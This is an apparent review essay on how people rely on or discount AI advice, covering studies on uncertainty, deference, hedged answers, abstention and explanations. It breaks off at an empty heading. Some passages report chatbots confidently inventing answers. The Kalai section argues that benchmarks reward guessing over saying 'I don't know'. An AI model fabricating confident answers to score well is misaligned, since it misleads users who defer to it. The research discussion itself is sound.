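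### Experts, novices and mistakes that people never see

It is partly sensible for experts to discount advice, because they have more reasons for their own judgments. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI reading is more likely to be right than a novice who does. But discounting also leads experts to reject good advice, as Logg's forecasters did, and as experienced radiologists did when they ignored correct AI readings. People may discount advice just because they feel expert. Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-rated experts accepted less AI advice than self-rated non-experts. Zonca's more overconfident participants also discounted advice more. In the first experiment, participants' confidence averaged 69%, while their accuracy was 46%.

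How much people trust AI advice depends as much on whether they see the AI fail as on who they are. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to spot lies with an AI adviser's help. Those who relied on a poor adviser without knowing its quality did worse than they would have done alone. Their accuracy recovered once the researchers revealed how good the adviser was. Participants had expected too much of AI and, until then, had seen nothing in the task to correct that.

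Most people who ask a chatbot for advice seldom learn of its mistakes, so algorithm aversion should be rarer among them than Dietvorst's experiments might suggest. It should be stronger in jobs such as weather forecasting, where errors become obvious the next day.

Visible outcomes can also mislead, since a sound investment can lose money in its first month. In the ChatGPT investment experiments, seeing interim results weakened people's appreciation of AI because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. But feedback doesn't always put people off a machine altogether. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective when they had pay and feedback.

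### What under-reliance costs

How much accuracy people lose by discounting advice depends on how much better the adviser is. Suppose the driver whose journey-time estimates are typically off by 20 minutes gives every adviser a weight of 0.36, as Zonca's participants did. The errors below are again expected squared errors, and hers would be 400 without advice. As before, her errors and the adviser's are unrelated and average zero.

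| Adviser's typical error | At weight 0.36 | At the best weight | If she copies the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 167 | 24 | 25 |
| 10 minutes | 177 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 minutes | 216 | 200 | 400 |
| 40 minutes | 371 | 320 | 1,600 |

Someone who moves only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate loses little accuracy when the adviser is as good as she is. Even if the adviser's typical error is twice hers, she ends up slightly more accurate than she would be alone. Moving that far is therefore a fairly safe habit for someone who knows nothing about an adviser.

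If she gives the advice a weight of 0.36, she keeps 41% of her own squared error however accurate the adviser becomes. With the best adviser in the table, her squared error is about seven times what it could be. A fixed habit of discounting advice will therefore do more harm as AI systems improve.

Zonca's participants lost accuracy this way. The most accurate adviser raised their accuracy by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 17 in the second, but they finished 12 and 10 points below what they could have achieved with the same information. They were also 6 and 4 points less accurate than the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it. The third of participants who used advice best gained 13 points on average across all the advisers, while the third who used it worst gained almost nothing from most of them.

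This view assumes that the AI system is more accurate than the person it advises, which has to be established for each kind of question. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. An investor who put £100,000 into the models' portfolios could forgo as much as £42,000 over 20 years, although the professionals' fees would have offset much of that difference. A saver who gave the models' advice less weight and took somewhat more risk might well have ended up richer.

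## Whether feeling uncertain causes the deference

Each of the four views can explain why an unsure person accepts a chatbot's answer, so finding that unsure people defer more would not decide between them. But the views predict different results if researchers change one factor and hold the others constant.

| If researchers... | People want relief from uncertainty | People infer competence from confidence | People stop checking | People trust advice too little |
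|---|---|---|---|---|
| make people doubt who they are | More deference | No change, because the doubt is not about the question | No change | No change |
| make people doubt their own answers | More deference | More deference, because the adviser looks better by comparison | Little change once the machine has answered | More weight on advice, but still too little |
| make the adviser sound surer | More deference, even if people know it is no more accurate | More deference, unless people know it is no more accurate | More deference, because less prompts them to check | More weight on advice, but too little if the adviser is good |
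| raise the cost of mistakes | More deference, if not knowing becomes more unpleasant | Little change in whose answer people prefer | Less deference to wrong answers, because people check more | Continued discounting, at a higher price |

Most of the evidence concerns people's doubts about their own answers. This evidence does little to separate the views, because three of them predict that people who doubt their answers will use advice more. An experiment that made people doubt who they are would be much more informative, because only the relief view predicts that this would affect their use of advice.

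### People who doubt their own answers

In Colombatto and colleagues' event-planning study, participants could ask for a plan written by ChatGPT, and did so for 81% of events. The odds of asking were about five times higher for each standard deviation by which participants were less confident in themselves, and rose about as much with each standard deviation of extra confidence in the AI system.

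Doubt predicted who would ask for advice much better than it predicted how much of the advice they would use. More than half of the plans that participants submitted after seeing ChatGPT's were over 80% similar to it. Being one standard deviation less confident raised the similarity by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People's estimates of their own knowledge show a similar pattern. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to judge whether statements about food were facts or myths, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two". Participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict, and then its explanation. The odds of looking at the verdict were about 1.8 times as high for those who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average as for those who rated it above average.

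Neither result shows that feeling unsure made people turn to the AI system. Someone who has never organised a staff retreat has good reason to be unsure and to want help. A confident planner may ask for less help because she plans well, in which case lowering her confidence without changing her ability would not make her ask for more.

Confidence in a related skill seems to matter less. In *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making* (Xavier, Hughes and Korunka, 2026), 549 British professionals allocated a budget, saw an AI system's input and decided again. About 28% changed their allocation. Overall, the study did not find that people with more creative self-efficacy, or belief in their ability to produce creative ideas, stuck to their first decision more often, although the researchers had expected this.

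This is only weak evidence that self-confidence plays no role, because people can doubt their creativity and still be confident in their budgeting. Xavier and colleagues also counted any change as a revision, even one that moved away from the AI system's recommendation.

None of these studies changed how confident people felt before they saw the advice. The closest to a causal test is the earlier work in which experimenters made people anxious before a task and found that they took more advice, but that work did not involve AI.

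### People who dislike uncertainty

If people defer because not knowing is unpleasant, those who find it most unpleasant should defer most. Shaw and Nave tested this in their first experiment with a rigged chatbot. After the puzzles, participants completed a 15-item questionnaire on need for closure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset that includes the same questionnaire, lists items such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" and "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved".

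Among people who consulted the chatbot, those who scored one standard deviation higher on need for closure had about twice the odds of adopting its answer (odds ratio 2.11, p = .036). People with higher scores were no more likely to consult it, and need for closure made no reliable difference to accuracy.

This result is the most direct link between AI advice and a wish for certainty, but it is fragile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05, or almost no effect, to 4.25. Shaw and Nave tested need for closure against three outcomes, and the usual correction for three tests would lower the threshold for significance from .05 to about .017. They also tested several other traits, which makes a chance finding even more likely. They did not use the questionnaire in their two later experiments, so they could not check whether the result replicated.

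The finding is also hard to interpret. It combines cases in which the chatbot was right with cases in which it was wrong, so it shows more deference but not necessarily more over-reliance. Several questionnaire items are about enjoying regular hours and a structured life, and someone can score highly on those without being bothered by an unsolved puzzle about a bat and a ball.

In *The Effects of Need for Cognitive Closure and Advice Quality*, Yang and Li (2022) tried to create a need for closure instead of measuring it. They had 145 students with no trading experience predict the prices of 30 stocks, see an adviser's prediction and predict again. Everyone had 15 seconds for each prediction, but only half saw a countdown, meant to make them want closure. The adviser was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others.

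The countdown had no effect on the ordinary weight of advice. Using a logarithmic version of the measure, Yang and Li found that students who saw the countdown took more advice from the less accurate adviser, but not from the more accurate one. The effect accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation. Yang and Li also treated each student's 30 predictions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

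Yang and Li also did not show that the countdown made anyone want closure. They inferred that it did from the effect they were trying to explain. Shaw and Nave's time limit, by contrast, did not make people more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Mei and colleagues measured people's tendencies toward buck-passing (habitually leaving decisions to others) and hypervigilance (deciding in a hurried, anxious way). If discomfort drives people to AI, people with either tendency should rely on it more.

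People with high buck-passing scores looked at ChatGPT's verdict on 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for people with low scores. This link weakened and was no longer clearly significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, knowledge and opinions of AI. Each extra point on the 12-point buck-passing scale was associated with 9% higher odds of reporting greater reliance on ChatGPT. Buck-passers also spent slightly less time on the explanations they opened. Anxious decision-makers were no more likely to look at the verdict and did not report relying on it more.

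That counts against the relief view, but not decisively. Anxious people also tended to be buck-passers (the correlation was 0.59), which makes the effects of the two tendencies hard to separate. Anxiety might lead people to pass the buck, in which case its effect would show up in the analysis as an effect of buck-passing.

Buck-passing does not clearly favour the relief view either. Someone could agree with the item "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me" because deciding is stressful or because better-informed people decide better.

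### Respect for authority

The analogy with strong leaders also predicts that people who believe in deferring to authority will turn to AI systems more often. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans about their religious lives and how often they asked chatbots for moral advice. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples.

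In the second sample, Zheng and colleagues examined whether respect for authority could explain this link. On its own, it seemed to account for almost a third of the link. It explained essentially nothing once they also included how often people sought moral advice from other sources, how open-minded they were, how humanlike they thought chatbots were and whether they saw chatbots as trusted moral authorities. The best explanation was that religious people ask for moral advice more often from all kinds of sources, such as friends and family. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities explained a smaller part.

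The survey gives little support to the idea that a general readiness to obey makes people consult AI. People who asked chatbots for moral advice tended to see them as authorities, but they may have formed that view by judging the chatbots' competence, or because they liked the answers they got. The statistical model also can't rule out that respect for authority leads people to consult chatbots indirectly, by making them more willing to see a chatbot as an authority.

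The survey measured how often people asked for advice but not whether they followed it, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that people followed it. A believer who asks a priest, a sister and a chatbot about a divorce may defer to none of them.

### Five experiments in which people could say "I don't know"

Most experiments on advice require an answer, so they can't show whether a person would rather have admitted ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants, who were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Few texts online describe such details, so language models tend to make them up.

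The researchers measured judgment suspension, or declining to answer. They counted "I don't know", blank responses and random typing as suspension, but not hesitant guesses such as "green?". In each experiment, they randomly assigned some participants to receive AI advice and others to answer alone.

In Study 1a, participants could ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, each question, but they never saw its name. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. In Study 1b and all later experiments, participants instead saw one of three answers the model had given in Study 1a, chosen at random. Studies 2 to 4 added money for some participants, and in Study 4 the AI answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it.

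| Percentage of questions | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, live AI | 35.7 | 6.4 | (not reported) | (not reported) |
| Study 1b, stored answers | 43.6 | 2.6 | (not reported) | (not reported) |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17.3 | 1.4 | 27.6 | 10.0 |
| Study 2, stakes | 21.1 | 1.8 | 33.4 | 17.3 |
| Study 3, no stakes | 31.7 | 1.7 | 27.8 | 10.5 |
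| Study 3, stakes | 40.7 | 7.8 | 26.9 | 16.0 |
| Study 4, unrequested advice, no stakes | 34.5 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 7.2 |
| Study 4, unrequested advice, stakes | 39.3 | 7.1 | 27.1 | 14.3 |

AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" in every experiment. In Study 1b, that answer fell from 44% of responses to 3%. Across Studies 2 to 4, participants with nothing at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

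They also became much more confident. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Those with nothing at stake averaged 29.6 without AI and got 27.6% right, so on average they had a good idea of how little they knew. With the AI answers they lost that awareness, averaging 75.9 while getting 10.0% right.

Some participants must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as using the AI system to fill gaps in their knowledge. In Study 2 without stakes, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers from about 55% to 89%. Just under half of that increase corresponds to fewer "I don't know" responses, and the rest to fewer right answers.

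In Study 4, participants with nothing at stake got 7.2% of answers right, little better than the 6% or so they would have got by copying every answer. Copying would have got some right because the researchers accepted one of the three stored answers about the colour of a cartoon turtle.

This is far more deference than people show in most experiments on advice, where they move about a third of the way towards the adviser. The design partly explains the difference. The questions were so hard that most participants had few reasons of their own to weigh against the advice, and participants didn't have to write down an answer before seeing the advice.

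### What the stakes changed

In Studies 2 to 4, about half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. On average, a participant's gain or loss per question was therefore

10 cents × (share right − share wrong)

In Study 2, participants with money at stake but no AI got 33.4% of questions right, declined 21.1% and got 45.5% wrong, losing about 1.2 cents a question. Those with AI got 17.3% right and 80.9% wrong, and lost about 6.4 cents a question. In Studies 3 and 4, participants lost less than a cent a question without AI and at least 6 cents with it. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question.

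Stakes did not reliably increase "I don't know" answers in Study 2. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten the payment rule, which they saw only once, and that asking for confidence ratings had encouraged guessing. In Study 3 they dropped the ratings and repeated the rule before every question. The share of "I don't know" answers then rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it.

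Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people answered "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. AI advice had a very large effect and money a small one, and neither clearly changed the other's effect.

Stakes also made people less dependent on the AI system. In Study 3, participants asked for its answer on an average of 5.3 of the six questions without stakes and 4.5 with them. In Study 4, participants could not avoid the advice, but stakes still doubled the share of questions they got right, from 7% to 14%. They must have rejected more of the AI answers, since the answers were the same with and without stakes.

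If people defer because they stop checking, some participants could have resisted the AI system all along by trying harder, and we would expect this pattern. But the researchers did not record whether anyone looked for the answers elsewhere, so the gain may have come from an internet search rather than closer thought.

The relief view fits less well. If higher stakes make not knowing more unpleasant, people should have become keener on the AI system's answers, but they became less keen. A defender could reply that 10 cents is too little to make anyone anxious. Someone frightened about her health may respond differently.

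### Whether the participants had good reason to answer

According to Marcoccia and colleagues, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what people could have known when they made it. When the researchers put the six film questions to three other AI systems, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right about the others.

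The stored answers also contained few signs that they were wrong. In one, a character in an Italian comedy drives "a 2007 Fiat 500". Another named an Alfa Romeo and wrongly listed Monica Bellucci in the role, which Paola Cortellesi plays. A participant who had seen the film might have noticed the wrong actress, but one who hadn't would have seen a precise answer from a source that is usually more accurate than they are.

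Under the payment rule, participants gain on average by answering whenever their answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Those who had AI and faced stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so by their own estimate they usually stood to gain by answering. Their mistake was believing the AI system, and given that belief, they had no reason to say "I don't know".

The results therefore fit the view that people infer competence from confidence at least as well as the view that they defer to relieve the discomfort of uncertainty. A person who believes an answer will stop saying "I don't know" even if not knowing never bothered them.

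### Drawn by uncertainty, or relieved by the answer

Uncertainty could be linked to deference in two ways. Feeling uncertain could lead people to consult the AI system and make them more willing to accept its answers. Or people could consult the system for any reason and stop feeling uncertain because they now have an answer. In the second case, uncertainty would fall whenever people deferred, but it would not have caused them to defer.

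In Study 4, "I don't know" responses almost disappeared even when the AI answer appeared on the screen without participants asking for it, as it does above the results of many internet searches. Comparing this result with Study 3 is less informative than it seems. Study 3 participants with nothing at stake asked for the answer on 88% of questions anyway, so removing the choice could have changed little.

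Other experiments show that an AI system's answer can change how sure people feel. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. People who had worked with a confident system stayed more confident after it was gone, and immediate feedback on their performance only partly corrected this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

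Colombatto and colleagues found a weaker effect in a second event-planning experiment, in which they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or plan alone. Advice made no difference to people who began with average self-confidence, but those who began less sure of themselves ended up more confident than equally unsure people without advice. This result only just reached significance (p = .042), and the advice did not change people's confidence about the next event they had to plan alone. The results may differ from Li's partly because ChatGPT's plans did not state how confident the system was.

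Chatbots can offer a conclusion even when the evidence doesn't support one. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) gave three chatbots ambiguous social situations, such as a friend who hasn't repaid a debt and may have forgotten it or decided not to pay. In 63 of 72 replies, the chatbot recommended an action that assumed one reading of the situation. In the debt case, Gemini hedged about the friend's motives and then advised a gentle conversation to "remove the ambiguity". A user given such a plan could feel that the matter was settled, but nobody has yet tested whether these replies have that effect.

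The evidence that answers reduce uncertainty is much stronger than the evidence that uncertainty causes deference. Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned access to AI, and Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned advice, so both could measure how the advice affected people, but neither randomly assigned uncertainty. The main evidence that doubt leads people to turn to AI is still the correlation between low self-confidence and asking for help.

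Doubt and a confident answer could both lead the same person to defer. The woman with the swollen ankles asked the chatbot because she was unsure, and its answer then ended her uncertainty. But preventing mistakes depends on knowing which matters more. If doubt is the cause, identifying and supporting anxious users would help. If the answer is the main cause, someone who felt calm and saw the same reassurance above a list of search results would be almost as likely to stay at home.

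### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would have to make people doubt themselves without making them doubt their answers. Research on leaders and groups suggests having some participants spend a few minutes writing about what makes them unsure who they are or where their lives are going, and others about what makes them feel sure. Everyone would then answer the same questions, with advice from an AI system and the option of saying "I don't know".

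The system would state its answers firmly to half of each group and hedge with the other half. Both versions would give the same answers and be right on, say, 70% of the questions. Participants would know this, so they would have no reason to treat firmness as a sign of accuracy.

- If people want relief from self-doubt, those who wrote about it should defer more, and the difference should be largest when the system is firm.
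- If people infer competence from confidence, neither the writing nor the firmness should matter, because they already know how accurate the system is.
- If people stop checking when an answer sounds finished, they should follow the firm system more often whichever topic they wrote about.
- If people trust advice too little, they should reject too many of the system's right answers in all four groups.

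Before showing any advice, the researchers would need to check that the writing made people doubt themselves without changing their confidence in their answers. The first part needs checking because the uncertain language in Kincaid's experiment on autocratic leaders did not make people doubt themselves. The second matters because if thinking about a failed marriage also made someone less sure about the capital of Australia, he might defer simply because the system seemed more likely to know.

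The questions should include personal ones as well as factual ones. Uncertainty-identity theory is about doubts that involve the self, so its supporters could dismiss a failed prediction about film trivia more easily than one about whether to move back to one's home town. Nobody can mark answers to personal questions right or wrong, so on those questions the researchers could measure only whether people adopted the advice, and would have to tell participants that both versions of the system had done equally well on questions with known answers.

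An experiment could also let half the participants choose whether to see the AI system's advice and show it to the other half automatically. If self-doubt mainly leads people to seek advice, it should increase requests in the first group but have little effect on deference in the second. If it makes people more willing to accept advice, it should increase deference in both groups.

Such an experiment would have to be large. In the research on groups, self-doubt correlated with identification at only about 0.14 when researchers asked about it directly or prompted people to dwell on it. If its effect on deference to a confident adviser were that size, an experiment would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether the effect disappears when the adviser hedges would take about 1,600, because it means comparing two differences. That is about twice as many people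 as in any one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments.

A further version could test the weakest part of the analogy with leaders, which is that an AI system belongs to no group. The researchers could recruit members of a trade union or a church and present the same system either as a general-purpose chatbot or as one that the organisation runs for its members. If uncertain people need a leader from their own group, self-doubt should increase deference only to the organisation's chatbot. If they need only a definite answer, self-doubt should increase deference to both.

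## Whether design can keep users' judgment engaged

If a confident answer does more than prior doubt to produce deference, designers could change the answer or when it appears. A good remedy has to improve appropriate reliance, so that people override more of the wrong advice and still follow the right advice. Reducing over-reliance alone is easier. For example, a chatbot could begin every reply by warning that it was probably wrong, but this would also discourage people from following its correct answers.

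### Tests that reward guessing

Chatbots might guess less if developers stopped rewarding guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) liken the tests developers give their models to school exams. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that guesses can therefore never score worse than one that answers "I don't know", and will sometimes score better. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used graded marks, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that included invented facts.

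Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability p of being right should therefore answer only if its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, and should decline. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, and should answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, as it did for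 Marcoccia's paid participants.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both would get 90% of 50 easy questions right and 20% of 50 hard ones, but one always answers and the other declines the hard questions.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | −80 |
| Declines hard questions | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 30 |

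Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to adopt such penalties. They argue that a separate test for made-up answers would do little if a model that did well on it fell behind on all the others. They also want the threshold stated in the question, because a model can't otherwise adjust its caution to match. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a mistake could do, so it would be much higher for advice about swollen ankles than for a film recommendation, but they consider this impractical.

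The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much of chatbots' overconfidence this explains. Some errors begin earlier, when a model learns to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of a model's training examples of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, appear only once, a well-calibrated model will get at least about 20% of such facts wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but most tests penalise declining. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Rewards for guessing could have caused that change, but so could rewards for answers that people like.

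### Wording that admits doubt

A model that signals its uncertainty accurately will help only if users respond sensibly to those signals. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four right and four wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

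| | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the system and increased their accuracy, while the effects of impersonal hedges were too small to distinguish from chance. Because half the system's answers were right, the averages imply that participants followed roughly 67% of its wrong answers without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges. They followed at least 95% of its right answers in both cases, so their reliance became more appropriate with first-person hedges.

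The researchers assigned the hedges to answers at random, so the hedges can't have worked by pointing out the errors. In the first-person group, participants were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%). They reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, so the hedges seem to have prompted some checking and perhaps made people more careful in general. But people who had no AI answers, and nearly always searched for themselves, were about as accurate as the first-person group, so the hedges mostly undid the harm from a system that was wrong half the time.

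Expressions of doubt should help more if they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people attempt 20 logic puzzles, then showed them suggestions from a simulated AI system, each labelled high, medium or low confidence. Half the suggestions were right. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the suggestion (high for a right one, low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was the wrong way round. Participants' score for appropriate reliance was 0.47 with fitting labels and 0.25 with misleading ones.

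Much of the harm came from low-confidence labels on correct suggestions. Participants who had started with a wrong answer usually rejected these suggestions. A developer who made a chatbot hedge about everything could therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance. The size of these effects is uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles with labels that matched the suggestions' accuracy may have been easier or harder than the rest.

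### Chance in the outcome and gaps in knowledge

Even an accurate statement of doubt can mislead people if they don't know where the doubt comes from. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) give the example of an aunt who sells rural homes and can offer only a wide price range for a luxury home in the city. She may be unsure because she knows little about such homes (epistemic uncertainty) or because their prices vary unpredictably (aleatoric uncertainty). They used this distinction in two experiments on AI-assisted house-price estimates. In one, they attributed the system's uncertainty to one source or the other, and in the other they showed how much each source contributed.

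A buyer should respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. If the aunt lacks knowledge, he should ask someone who sells city homes. If prices are unpredictable, a better-informed adviser would still be unsure, and the buyer has no reason to trust his own guess over the aunt's.

A buyer who confuses gaps in knowledge with chance can give an AI system's price estimate too little weight. Suppose gaps in knowledge put his own estimate off by $20,000 and the system's by $10,000, while chance moves the final price by another $30,000. These are all standard deviations, and the errors are unrelated. Chance affects both estimates equally, so the best weight for the system's estimate depends only on the gaps in knowledge and is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. But if the system reports only its total uncertainty, about $32,000, and he compares that with his own $20,000, he will give its estimate a weight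 of about 0.29, even though the reported figure is accurate and the system's estimate is better than his.

### Systems that sometimes decline to advise

AI abstention, in which a system withholds its advice in some cases, keeps users from following bad answers in those cases. It helps only if the user then does better alone or finds a better source. In the earlier example, the model would get only 20% of the hard questions right. If it declines to answer them, a user who would get 40% right alone benefits, but one who would get 10% right does worse.

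Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group's system displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, and the instructions explained that the system would advise when its input was judged beneficial. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on those two.

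Among the quarter of participants who rated themselves most expert, acceptance rose from 38.2% with constant advice to 53.3% with abstention. Among everyone else, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though this fall was not significant in the main model. Because the second group was three times as large, the two changes roughly cancelled out in the whole sample. Participants' actual accuracy did not affect their response to abstention.

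Withholding advice some of the time seems to have stopped self-rated experts from losing interest in it. When their first answers were wrong, those who received constant advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. Those whose system sometimes abstained accepted 61% and then 67%. This group also reported less mental effort (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), which Wolczynski and colleagues think kept them receptive. But in their own model, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

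Because all the advice in the experiment was correct and the system abstained at random, the results show how receptive people were, but not whether abstention protects them from errors. Accepting more advice could only help these participants, and an exploratory analysis suggests that abstention did make the experts' final answers more accurate. With a fallible system, the same receptivity could lead experts to accept more mistakes. So far, the evidence better supports abstention as a remedy for experts' under-reliance than for novices' over-reliance.

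### Answering first and asking for advice

If people stop checking once a machine has answered, delaying the answer may help. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried three ways of delaying it. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI system that was right about 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the system's verdict at once or had to ask for it. When they had to ask, they did so for only 27% of the pairs. They did slightly worse than with automatic advice when the system was right, because they often decided without it. They did somewhat better when it was wrong, though this difference could have been due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same. Participants were also more likely to follow a verdict they had asked for, perhaps because they asked when they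 could not decide.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but sometimes had to ask for the system's score for how similar the two faces were. They asked on 13% of pairs, apparently when they already doubted the verdict, and were then less likely to follow it, which made them less accurate when it was right.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the verdict only if it disagreed with their answer. They switched in 44% of those cases. They ended up right on 93.2% of pairs, compared with 92.3% when they saw the verdict immediately, but the difference was not significant.

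This design doesn't prompt people to think again when they make the same mistake as the system. Participants did so on 1.9% of pairs, and switched to a wrong verdict on only 0.9%. In total, their answers matched the system's errors on 2.8% of pairs, compared with 2.1% when they saw the verdict at once. The system's disagreement helps people correct their mistakes, but its agreement is weak evidence that both are right.

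Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then also reject correct advice more often. This is a poor trade-off when a system is right about more than nine pairs in ten, because there is little over-reliance to remove.

Answering first may be more useful when the person has information that the system lacks. If the woman with the swollen ankles had first written down everything that had changed since she started her tablets, she might have mentioned her breathlessness at night. The chatbot could then have given her different advice. But this takes time, and people who want a quick answer may refuse.

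### Tools for checking

Designers can also make an answer easier to check after it appears. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify*, in their experiment with the false health information about ginger and chemotherapy. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two other groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported it, which one group had to click and the other could ignore. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button.

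According to McVerry, the warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of the participants checked the information when they had the option. Those who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, although this can't explain an effect among people who had to click. A bigger limitation is that all the information was false, so any loss of trust looked like an improvement. Measuring appropriate reliance would also have required testing whether people who checked true information still believed it.

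People are more likely to check an answer when checking takes little effort. Kim and colleagues provided links to sources, but participants clicked at least one for only about a third of the answers. Yet they said that their own reading of the sources had informed roughly two-thirds of their final answers. One participant explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

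In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), participants had the evidence on the same page as the AI system's verdict, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Those who trusted the system less said they used the evidence more.

### Explanations

A system could also explain its answers, which might let users spot bad reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun that includes the study by Warren and colleagues, distinguishes three qualities in explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and useful if it helps the reader achieve a goal such as making a better decision. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can give people confidence in an answer that the model reached for other reasons.

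Warren and colleagues tested how useful explanations are by asking 208 people to evaluate eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated its certainty, and half its verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated.

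| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |

Explanations made no reliable difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. They did make people less likely to open all the evidence, presumably because the explanations seemed like adequate summaries. Participants also rated the explanations as more helpful than the restated verdict, so people can find an explanation helpful even when it does not improve their decisions.

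Everyone in this study could consult the evidence, which may have made up for poor explanations. A chatbot user who sees only a fluent explanation could do worse. Evidence can also mislead, as citations did for the dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of credibility.

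### Three remedies in one experiment

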